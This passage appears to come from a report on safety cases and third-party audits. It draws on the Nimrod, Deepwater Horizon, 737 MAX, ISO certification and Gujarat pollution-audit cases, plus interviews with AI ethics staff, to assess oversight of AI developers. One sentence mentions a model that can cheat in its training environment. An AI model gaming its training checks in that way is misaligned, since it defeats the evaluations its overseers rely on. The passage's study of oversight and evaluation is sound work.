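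In his 2009 review, summarised in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, and its team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

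The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected several of the mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists them:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
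| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, the operational fleet had about one leak a fortnight |

According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, no aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The project team was supposed to involve the operators but didn't. Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was that everyone already believed the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for 30 years, so asking the mechanics must have seemed unnecessary.

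The evidence about the paperwork is firmer than the evidence about what caused the fire. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, so they relied on photographs and recovered recordings. The original inquiry considered an overflow during refuelling and a leaking coupling equally likely sources of the fuel. Haddon-Cave thought the overflow was more likely, but a coroner disagreed.

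Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. This is plausible, but it assumes that the ministry would have paid for a remedy while its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 percent. Still, it was clear without hindsight that H73 deserved attention, because the hazard was already on the list and a hot-air pipe had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. The process failed because the people who signed off the aircraft as safe did not have to go through the list of open hazards first.

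Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. He found similar faults in military safety cases generally, including reliance on consultants who might never have seen the aircraft and on auditors who checked the process instead of the substance. In his speech he recalled an inspector telling the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

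Haddon-Cave's speech describes the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced", but his own review shows that the ministry's team rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". Moving the work in-house would have helped only if the new team had also asked the mechanics and read the reports. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them to think about risk. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming safety from the start.

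### The Deepwater Horizon spill plan

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for months. BP had a 582-page plan for spills in the region and a 52-page plan for this site. Many pages of BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) carry the copyright notice of a contractor, the Response Group, alongside the names of the BP staff responsible for the document. The Response Group was a Houston firm with about 35 employees, according to its website.

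The Response Group had also written the plans of four other oil companies. The Press Herald reported from a congressional hearing in June 2010 that four of the five plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Three gave a telephone number for Peter Lutz, a marine scientist who had died in 2005. Representative Edward Markey put the overlap at 90 percent, according to PR Watch's *The Other Oil Giants?*, and some of the cover photographs were the same.

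Much of this copying was harmless. Companies that drill in the same sea and hire the same clean-up firms ought to have similar plans, and *NTL 2002-G09* (2002), guidance from the Minerals Management Service, then the federal offshore regulator, allowed one regional plan to cover many wells. The mention of walruses had no effect on the spill, but it suggests that nobody with local knowledge had read the plans closely at any of four companies or at the regulator, which approved all five plans.

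The claims about capacity were much more serious. BP said its combined response could remove 20 million gallons of oil from the water a day. About that much leaked in the first six weeks, and crews skimmed only a small fraction of it, according to an Associated Press analysis that The Christian Science Monitor published as *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. BP had also estimated a 21 percent chance that oil would reach the Louisiana coast within a month, but an oily sheen reached the Mississippi delta in nine days.

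The forecast put the chance at 21 percent, so the outcome does not show that it was dishonest. The capacity claim is harder to defend, because BP could have checked it by counting boats and skimmers and running exercises in ordinary Gulf weather. Its own plan acknowledged that floating barriers don't work in waves above three to four feet, which are common in the Gulf. Exxon Mobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, conceded at the hearing that the companies were "not well-equipped" to handle such spills. He added that the worst-case figures in Exxon's plan came from methods the regulator and the Coast Guard required. Exxon had to calculate those figures, but its permit did not depend on whether it could handle a spill of that size.

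This closely fits Clarke's description of a fantasy document. His publisher, the University of Chicago Press, asked him to comment while the oil was still flowing, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. But a better spill plan would not have prevented the explosion. Representative Henry Waxman told the hearing, in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010), that BP appeared to have taken shortcuts on the well in the days before the blowout. Those were engineering decisions, separate from the spill plan. An honest plan would have given a much lower figure for recovery capacity. The regulator would then have had to decide whether to allow drilling that could cause a spill the industry could not clean up, a decision the approved plans let it avoid.

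Tillerson also said that Exxon "would not have drilled the well the way they did". He had an obvious interest in saying so. If he was right, companies with nearly identical safety documents had important differences in how they drilled, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

### The 737 MAX and the employees who acted for the regulator

Accidents can also happen when insiders who know the machine do much of the checking, as they did at Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a false reading from a single sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

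The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests in this work. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, supervised by an FAA office of a few dozen. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to this group, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

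Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, its engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at lower speeds. The company did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general they had not. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

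According to the September 2020 final report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, one of Boeing's delegated employees asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four delegated employees knew about the session, and none told the FAA.

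The committee also published a Boeing survey from November 2016. Of the delegated employees who replied, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor feature, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

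The survey shows that delegated employees felt pressure, but not that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and respond with a familiar procedure. That assumption was in line with industry practice, though it looks much worse in hindsight. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first accident, including a badly calibrated sensor. Hindsight is less of an excuse for the FAA's response to that accident. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

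The MAX safety assessment probably described the original design reasonably well. It became misleading when the design changed and nobody made sure that the officials relying on it knew about the change. The delegated employees were close enough to the engineering to notice, but their careers depended on the company whose work they were checking. In December 2020, Congress responded with a law that requires the FAA to approve such employees individually and penalises managers who interfere with them.

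### How much carries over to AI

All three investigations examined failures, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Haddon-Cave found bad safety cases across the British armed forces, and four other oil companies had much the same spill plan as BP, yet most of those aircraft and wells did not have disasters. Poor documents are evidently common and catastrophes are rare, so a poor document on its own predicts little. The investigations do describe in detail how existing knowledge failed to influence decisions.

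In each of these cases, somebody knew about the problem or could have found it with a little effort. Mechanics knew about the fuel leaks, any marine biologist could have removed the mention of walruses from the plan, and a Boeing engineer had asked the right question about the sensor. Some AI hazards are like this. The researcher who wrote a training environment may know that a model can cheat in it, and the infrastructure team knows which servers an internal agent can reach. Haddon-Cave's advice to involve the people who do the work applies directly to these hazards.

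It applies less well to dangers that nobody understands yet. No mechanic could have settled the disagreement between METR's reviewers and Anthropic over the July 15 models. A developer can involve all its engineers and still produce a safety case that is wrong, or one that promises to control something nobody knows how to control. A long list of open hazards may then be a sign of honesty, provided the person who approves the release has to read it.

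AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority notes that airlines can divide safety arguments among manufacturer, maintainer and operator because commercial flying takes place in a "stable and well-understood context". The Nimrod's safety case did not match the aircraft even though the basic design was decades old, and one important revision to the MAX made its assessment out of date. An AI developer may make many such changes during one outside review, so a safety case needs to identify the exact version it covers, and someone has to decide which changes invalidate it.

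AI developers can copy a model, rerun the same tests after every change, and keep a complete record of what an internal agent did, whereas Boeing could not crash an airliner to check a revised limit. This makes it easier to keep the evidence up to date than in aviation, at least for hazards that someone has worked out how to test.

The MAX is the most troubling precedent for proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies. Boeing's delegated employees had the access that outside AI evaluators often lack, but it was not enough to prevent the crashes. Embedded evaluators would at least have a different employer, although the developer might still be paying that employer. None of these accidents involved an independent outsider who worked alongside the engineers from early in the design, so they don't directly show whether that arrangement would have worked better.

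## What happened when firms in other fields paid outsiders to audit or certify them?

Companies that pay outsiders to audit or certify them are more ordinary than the ones accident investigators study. Researchers have compared many of them with each other and with uncertified companies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers also changed the auditors' terms and measured how the audited factories responded.

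Much of this research concerns two families of standards from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 9000 covers how a company manages quality, and ISO 14001 covers how it manages its effects on the environment. A company that wants a certificate sets up the required procedures, then chooses and pays a certification body to check that it has them and follows them. ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions, so a certified factory may pollute more than an uncertified one. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, also covers management procedures.

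### One standard, two groups of engineers

In *Making Standards Stick* (2012), organisational researcher Kurt Sandholtz compared engineering groups within a single company that had to comply with the same ISO 9000 standard. One group integrated the standard into its daily work, while another decoupled it, meeting the standard on paper but designing products much as before.

Sandholtz's explanation emphasises how well the standard fitted the engineers' view of their profession. Engineers already follow many rules, such as having a colleague review a design, and regard them as part of doing the job well. They are more likely to accept a new procedure if engineers helped to shape it and it resembles what a careful engineer would do anyway. Engineers tend to treat a procedure as paperwork if managers impose it and it seems to replace engineers' judgement.

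Suppose a procedure requires a second engineer to approve the test results before a design goes to the factory. A group that has integrated the rule holds the design until the engineer approves the results, while a group that has decoupled it collects the missing signatures the week before the auditor visits, so both have a complete file by the time of the audit.

Meyer and Rowan's theory is mostly about pressures on whole organisations, such as customers who expect a certificate. Both groups faced much the same pressures, so these can't easily explain why the groups behaved differently. The groups may have differed in their managers, deadlines or products, and a comparison this small can't rule out those causes. Still, the difference between them is a good reason to doubt any single verdict on a company. At an AI developer, the evaluation team might follow the safety framework closely while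 the researchers who write training environments have never opened it.

### Certificates without the practice

In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared the environmental performance of facilities with and without ISO 14001 certificates. Certified facilities as a group performed no better than uncertified ones. When the researchers separated the certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard, only those that had implemented it well outperformed the uncertified ones.

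A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of facility it has hired. A well-run factory may be better at both implementation and controlling pollution, so the result doesn't prove that good implementation reduces pollution. But it does suggest that studies of certification will reach different answers depending on how many careful implementers they include. Some studies have been more favourable, including one from 2005 in which Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported that certified American facilities had reduced their emissions more than comparable uncertified ones.

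Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found a good deal of ceremonial behaviour alongside some real improvement. ISO 14001 is supposed to make environmental concerns part of daily activities. Boiral points out that a company can't achieve this just by giving its environmental department some technical measures to look after, because many more people have to take responsibility. But a certificate also publicises the organisation's legitimacy, and it can do so even if those people don't take part.

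In earlier research on ISO 9000, Boiral conducted almost 50 interviews away from the workplace, because the standard's commercial importance often led people to speak of it uncritically. The interviewees were often critical, and many gave the system only superficial support. Boiral sorted them into quality enthusiasts, dissidents and "ceremonial integrators". An auditor who interviews staff at work, in meetings their manager has arranged, may hear mostly from the enthusiasts.

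Companies also choose which parts of a standard to ignore. *Decoupling of a management standard* examined 21 certified organisations in Bulgaria and found that they deliberately failed to comply with certain requirements they had formally adopted, on documentation and top management's commitment. The lack of commitment is more worrying, because senior managers decide whether other staff have time to follow the rest of the standard.

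Circumstances inside a firm may contribute to such behaviour, along with outside pressure, the usual explanation. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* drew on 65 interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight Spanish firms. It traced symbolic adoption largely to internal circumstances, contrary to what institutional theory would suggest. These firms were small, so the finding may not apply to a large AI developer, which has more staff to assign to a standard.

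In 2006 Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China and found that firms chose to implement the standard more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish failures. This is close to the economic account of decoupling. All the firms were certified, so the certification bodies' visits had evidently not been enough to bring them to the same level of compliance.

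Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found a similar effect of government monitoring in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records. The finding about threats doesn't fit the idea that facilities simply weigh penalties. People may work harder at a promise they made freely, although regulators presumably also threaten the facilities they trust least.

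### The Gujarat experiment

None of those studies could separate the effect of an auditor's terms from the character of the companies that accepted them. An experiment in Gujarat did this by assigning the terms at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

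Gujarat had required outside audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports and close a factory that filed no report.

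Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The factories had gone to court to end the scheme, complaining that the regulator never acted on the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the High Court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to make sure the data did "not collect dust in the archives".

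#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
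- Engineers from independent colleges went back to measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks". Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

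The parts of the system were meant to support each other. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than one that skipped the measurements, but the new flat fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. Higher pay alone would therefore have left many auditors better off inventing their readings. Even the 17,500-rupee difference between the highest and lowest rates in the second year was less than the extra cost of doing the work. For the system to work, auditors also had to fear that a back-check would expose them and lose them future business.

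#### What happened to the reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers make unannounced checks at some of the factories under the old system too. The difference is clearest for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of that limit.

| Factories | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
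|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the particle limit, but 59 percent of the back-check readings were above it. So at most 44 percent of the auditors' passes could have been correct. An auditor who had measured nothing had good reason to report a reading just under the limit, because it passed the factory without looking suspiciously good.

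Across all the pollutants, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings at factories under the old system met the standard, while about 56 percent of back-checked readings did. A reading that an auditor had passed therefore had at most a 66 percent chance of meeting the standard, compared with 56 percent for readings overall. Under the new system, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 92 percent for a passed reading.

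The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better auditors moving to the new system. At least in Gujarat, auditors could be much more impartial when they were rewarded for honesty. This is a problem for the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Max Bazerman and other researchers, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

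Some of the gap between reports and back-checks may have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because they arranged their visits in advance and a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. But advance notice can hardly account for so many readings landing just under the limit, and it wouldn't explain why the gap shrank so much under the new terms, when factories still knew the dates.

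#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was an estimated 0.30 standard deviations lower. The estimated reduction in air pollution was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from no effect. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, says in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, that factories reduced air and water pollutants by 28 percent, which hides this difference.

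The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which polluted less but did not necessarily meet the limits. This is probably because they had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in under 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent.

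A few extremely high readings at old-system factories also increased the estimated average reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argued against capping because the same factories had long records of violations and other high readings. Under either estimate, factories reduced water pollution, but this improvement was smaller and less certain than the improvement in the audit reports.

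The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed, but two results offer clues. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system factories after someone had back-checked their work. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

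About 30 percent of factories under each system filed no audit report in the first year, often claiming that the requirement did not apply to them. The researchers found signs that particularly dirty factories avoided filing under the old system. More honest auditors still can't report on a company that never lets them in, and any AI scheme that developers can join or leave freely has the same problem.

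#### From the experiment to the rulebook

Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version of the reforms in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. It included random assignment of auditors, fees set in advance and rechecking by academic auditors. The approved changes left out the bonus for accuracy, although it is the only part with separate evidence of a sizeable effect. J-PAL says that software now matches auditors to factories so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. J-PAL reports no later measurement of whether the statewide audits stayed accurate.

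India then adopted part of the idea nationally when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules say that auditors should be assigned at random and may not audit work they helped to prepare, but they leave fees to later guidelines and don't explicitly require back-checks. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire these auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

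Random assignment is the easiest part to write into a rule, but if a government copied only that, an auditor whom nobody rechecked could still save money by skipping the measurements, and a factory could still offer a bribe. Duflo and colleagues made a similar point about pay, citing research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that found higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

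### Who audits the supply chain?

Large retailers and clothing brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

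These audits weren't assigned at random. Buyers may pay for audits of the factories that worry them most, and those audits would find more violations whatever the auditors' incentives. No back-checks were done to establish the true number of violations. Still, the finding about payment is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, and the finding about training shows that auditors need skill as well as independence, since an honest auditor who can't recognize a forged time sheet will pass the factory.

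Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of companies that received financial ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

A good reputation could in theory protect an auditor from these pressures, because a false report would put its other business at risk. This should work best where a few well-known firms dominate, as they do in accounting. Duflo and colleagues accept the argument but think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without a regulator. Arthur Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms when it audited Enron. The small group of organisations that evaluate frontier AI models also depend on their reputations, but they get much of their work from a few developers, so an evaluator that offends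 one could lose a large share of its work.

The finding about repeat visits is hard to apply in complicated industries. An auditor who returns to the same factory may become reluctant to embarrass managers they have come to know, which is a reason to send someone new. But an accountant may need a year to understand a large company's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in such settings should stay with a client for longer than a year. Replacing an AI evaluator who has just learned how a developer runs its training would mean that someone else has to learn it. It may be better to keep the first evaluator and have a second one, whom the developer hasn't chosen, repeat some of the work.

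### Do outsiders do worse than a company's own staff?

The research so far compares outsiders working under different terms. A company could also hire employees to do the work, and there are several reasons to think they would do it better.

A contract limits what outsiders examine. An evaluator hired to test a finished model for biological risks has no reason to read the scoring rules used in training, and may not be allowed to, whereas an employee can ask a colleague about them. Outsiders also take much of what they have learned with them when the contract ends. Six months later, the developer may have a test with a pass mark of 20 percent and nobody who remembers why that mark was chosen. Outsiders usually have little authority over engineers, too. They can recommend a delay but not order one, and the contractors who wrote most of the Nimrod safety case couldn't require anyone at the ministry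 to read it.

Employees also often lack authority, like the safety staff whom Provan and colleagues observed, and they have careers to protect, as Boeing's delegated staff did. An outsider with several clients can more easily risk annoying one, provided none of them is too important.

Outsiders may also know more. Someone who has examined twenty companies will recognise a weak test that the people running it consider normal. Outsiders can also help employees who already agree with them. A safety lead who has been asking for a month in which to fix a problem may get it once the problem appears in an outside report that the board will read. This effect would be hard to detect from records, because the outsiders would seem to have discovered a problem that the staff already knew about.

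Many companies combine in-house and outside help. *Effect of Systems to Manage Environmental Aspects on Environmental Performance* surveyed chemical facilities and found that 68 percent used outside consultants for their wastewater. About 32 percent trained their environmental employees both in-house and externally, close to the share that relied on either method alone.

Direct comparisons of how well insiders and outsiders do the same job are rare. The most useful one comes from internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls and accounts during the year, while a separate external auditor gives an opinion on the published accounts. Before 2002, American companies could staff internal audit themselves, hire an outside firm, or hire the same firm that did their external audit. After Enron, Congress banned the last arrangement for listed companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act,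 because the external auditor would have been relying on its own work.

In *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2012), Douglas Prawitt, Nathan Sharp and David Wood examined data from before the ban. They found that companies that outsourced internal audit work to their external auditor, the arrangement Congress considered most dangerous, had a lower risk of misleading or fraudulent reporting than companies that kept the work in-house.

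One plausible explanation is that the audit firm already knew the company's accounts, so its internal audit staff knew where to look and could pass their findings directly to colleagues on the external audit. The firm also had reason to worry about misstatements because investors could sue it over the published accounts. The study doesn't show that Congress was wrong to ban the arrangement. Careful companies may have been more willing to let their auditors see everything, and the researchers measured the risk of misreporting, not the number of frauds. A ban might also be worthwhile if the arrangement usually helps but occasionally leads to a scandal like Enron.

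That study counts against the assumption that outsourcing the work necessarily weakens it. The external auditors in the study had wide access, knew the client over time and faced legal exposure if they got it wrong. Gujarat's auditors under the old system were outsiders too, but they made three short visits, received a fee that didn't cover the measurements and worked for a client who could replace them. So a developer that announces an outside evaluator discloses less than it seems to. Readers would learn more from the contract, particularly who can end it, what the evaluator may examine without asking, and whether anyone will repeat the tests.

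## What do studies of AI practitioners show about governance reaching their work?

Most direct research on AI teams covers companies' own staff. Since about 2019, academics have interviewed employees whose job is to make AI products fairer, safer or easier to explain, work that companies usually call "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". Like outside auditors, these employees depend on engineers in other teams to act on their advice.

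### Ethics staff and the launch date

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, were among the first to apply decoupling theory to ethics workers. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at large technology and consulting firms, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated, or freer to speak because they had already left their companies.

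Most interviewees found engineers friendly and willing in principle, but problems arose when following advice would take time. Product managers, who coordinate the people building a product and set their schedule, controlled the money and hours needed to relabel a dataset or run a fairness test. They were working towards a launch date that senior managers had set. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when there was little time left to change it. Interviewees had better experiences with teams that asked during the design stage, when advice could still change the product's direction.

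Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to find a comparable measure of their work. One intern studied whether a platform should slow some activity down to reduce harm. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money without the slowdown than with it, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him what score to aim for, 80 percent or 85, and often there was no clear answer. The question was fair, because engineers need a target to know when a task is finished, and a company that wanted the tools to affect its products could have set a provisional one.

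One intern's team had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Reorganisations like these especially hurt ethics staff, who had little formal authority and relied on personal contacts that could take months to build.

Where there was no formal procedure for raising a problem, whoever raised it bore the risk personally. An interviewee whom the researchers call Dave had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected to be the one who would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he had no protection if he did. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, who were often also the most committed to the work.

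In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found a similar lack of authority when they interviewed 26 people at eight companies in 2023. All had worked on AI ethics within the previous three years, and nine were engineers. One scientist who joined the preparations for a major launch was told that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found, even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist also had to write programs to scrape a product's output because the product team didn't provide access to a version that matched what customers would use, whereas most outside evaluators can at least query a model directly.

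Several of the study's most striking examples come from this one scientist, so they may reflect one company's habits. But other interviewees also said that ethics teams could measure a problem much more easily than they could get a product team to fix it. Many didn't know how product teams weighed their findings. Some were content with that, because they saw their role as supplying information and thought that product managers, who also had to consider cost and usefulness, should decide.

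### Who can stop a launch?

The ethics staff in both studies saw product managers as the people with power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. But the product managers generally saw themselves as upholding rules that senior leaders had set, and some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked for problems.

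A director told Ali and colleagues in an interview that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

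Ethics staff therefore looked to the product manager, product managers looked to senior leaders, and at least one senior manager relied on the launch review. A warning from an outside evaluator could follow the same route without reaching anyone who thinks it is their job to act. However, the interviews can't establish who made the launch decisions, because the researchers did not observe them and each group has a reason to say that someone else has the power.

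Smith and colleagues' survey also asked which precautions people had taken with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code:

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Took steps to protect private data | 47% |
| Took training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asked about a model's data or limitations | 38% |
| Documented data or models, or took similar steps towards transparency | 31% |
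| Used methods for explaining a model's output | 30% |
| Tested for bias | 30% |
| Audited the AI tools | 25% |
| Attacked a system deliberately to find its faults ("red teaming") | 14% |
| None of these | 20% |

These figures are probably too high, since respondents were reporting their own good conduct. Nearly a quarter of them worked in product marketing, and anyone who used a chatbot at work could take part, so some of the audits may have been limited.

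People were more likely to report each of these practices if they also reported committed leaders, stated principles or a company policy on generative AI. The strongest association was between having a policy and red teaming. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions, but their figure of 14.4 is an odds ratio. If 4 percent of people without a policy did red teaming, that ratio would imply that about 38 percent of otherwise similar people with a policy did, or roughly nine times as many. The estimate is shaky because only about 43 people in the survey had done any red teaming. The policy may not be the cause of the red teaming, since a company serious enough to attack its own systems is also likely to write a policy.

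Clear incentives were associated with expensive practices that need a team, such as audits and red teaming. They had no clear link to protecting private data or documenting a model, which one person can often do alone. Similarly, product managers said in interviews that they took small precautions on their own initiative but needed support from their superiors for anything that would delay a launch. Google funded the study, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees.

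### Where governance changed the work

Some practitioners did describe governance that engineers couldn't easily ignore. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, product teams at the companies with the most established programmes went through an AI ethics review before release, alongside the usual privacy and security reviews. They had to submit documents such as risk assessments and test results, which senior leaders read closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its favourable results. Reviewers made teams fix essential problems before release and scheduled slower repairs for later versions. Because product teams knew the review was coming, they had to think about possible harms earlier.

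Other ethics teams built their measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare two versions of a product. An engineer testing a change would then automatically see its effect on fairness next to its effect on the business. One interviewee warned that including the measurement did not ensure that people would act on it.

A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study described a tool in which staff recorded where each dataset came from and on what terms. Once someone approved the data, an approval number went into the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff could look it up. The tool works much like a gate and leaves evidence that an outsider could check. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a similar process, a compulsory assessment at the start of development that sent sensitive products to a committee for approval.

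Routine work on responsible AI seems to have become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on an enthusiastic individual or followed a public scandal. From 2023, researchers more often described regular procedures, developers who tested out of habit, and staff whose performance targets included good documentation.

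Most of these studies involved different people at different companies, so part of the change may come from who took part. Vaast, however, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and went back to the same people in 2023. They thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important, but this change in attitudes doesn't show that engineers were working differently.

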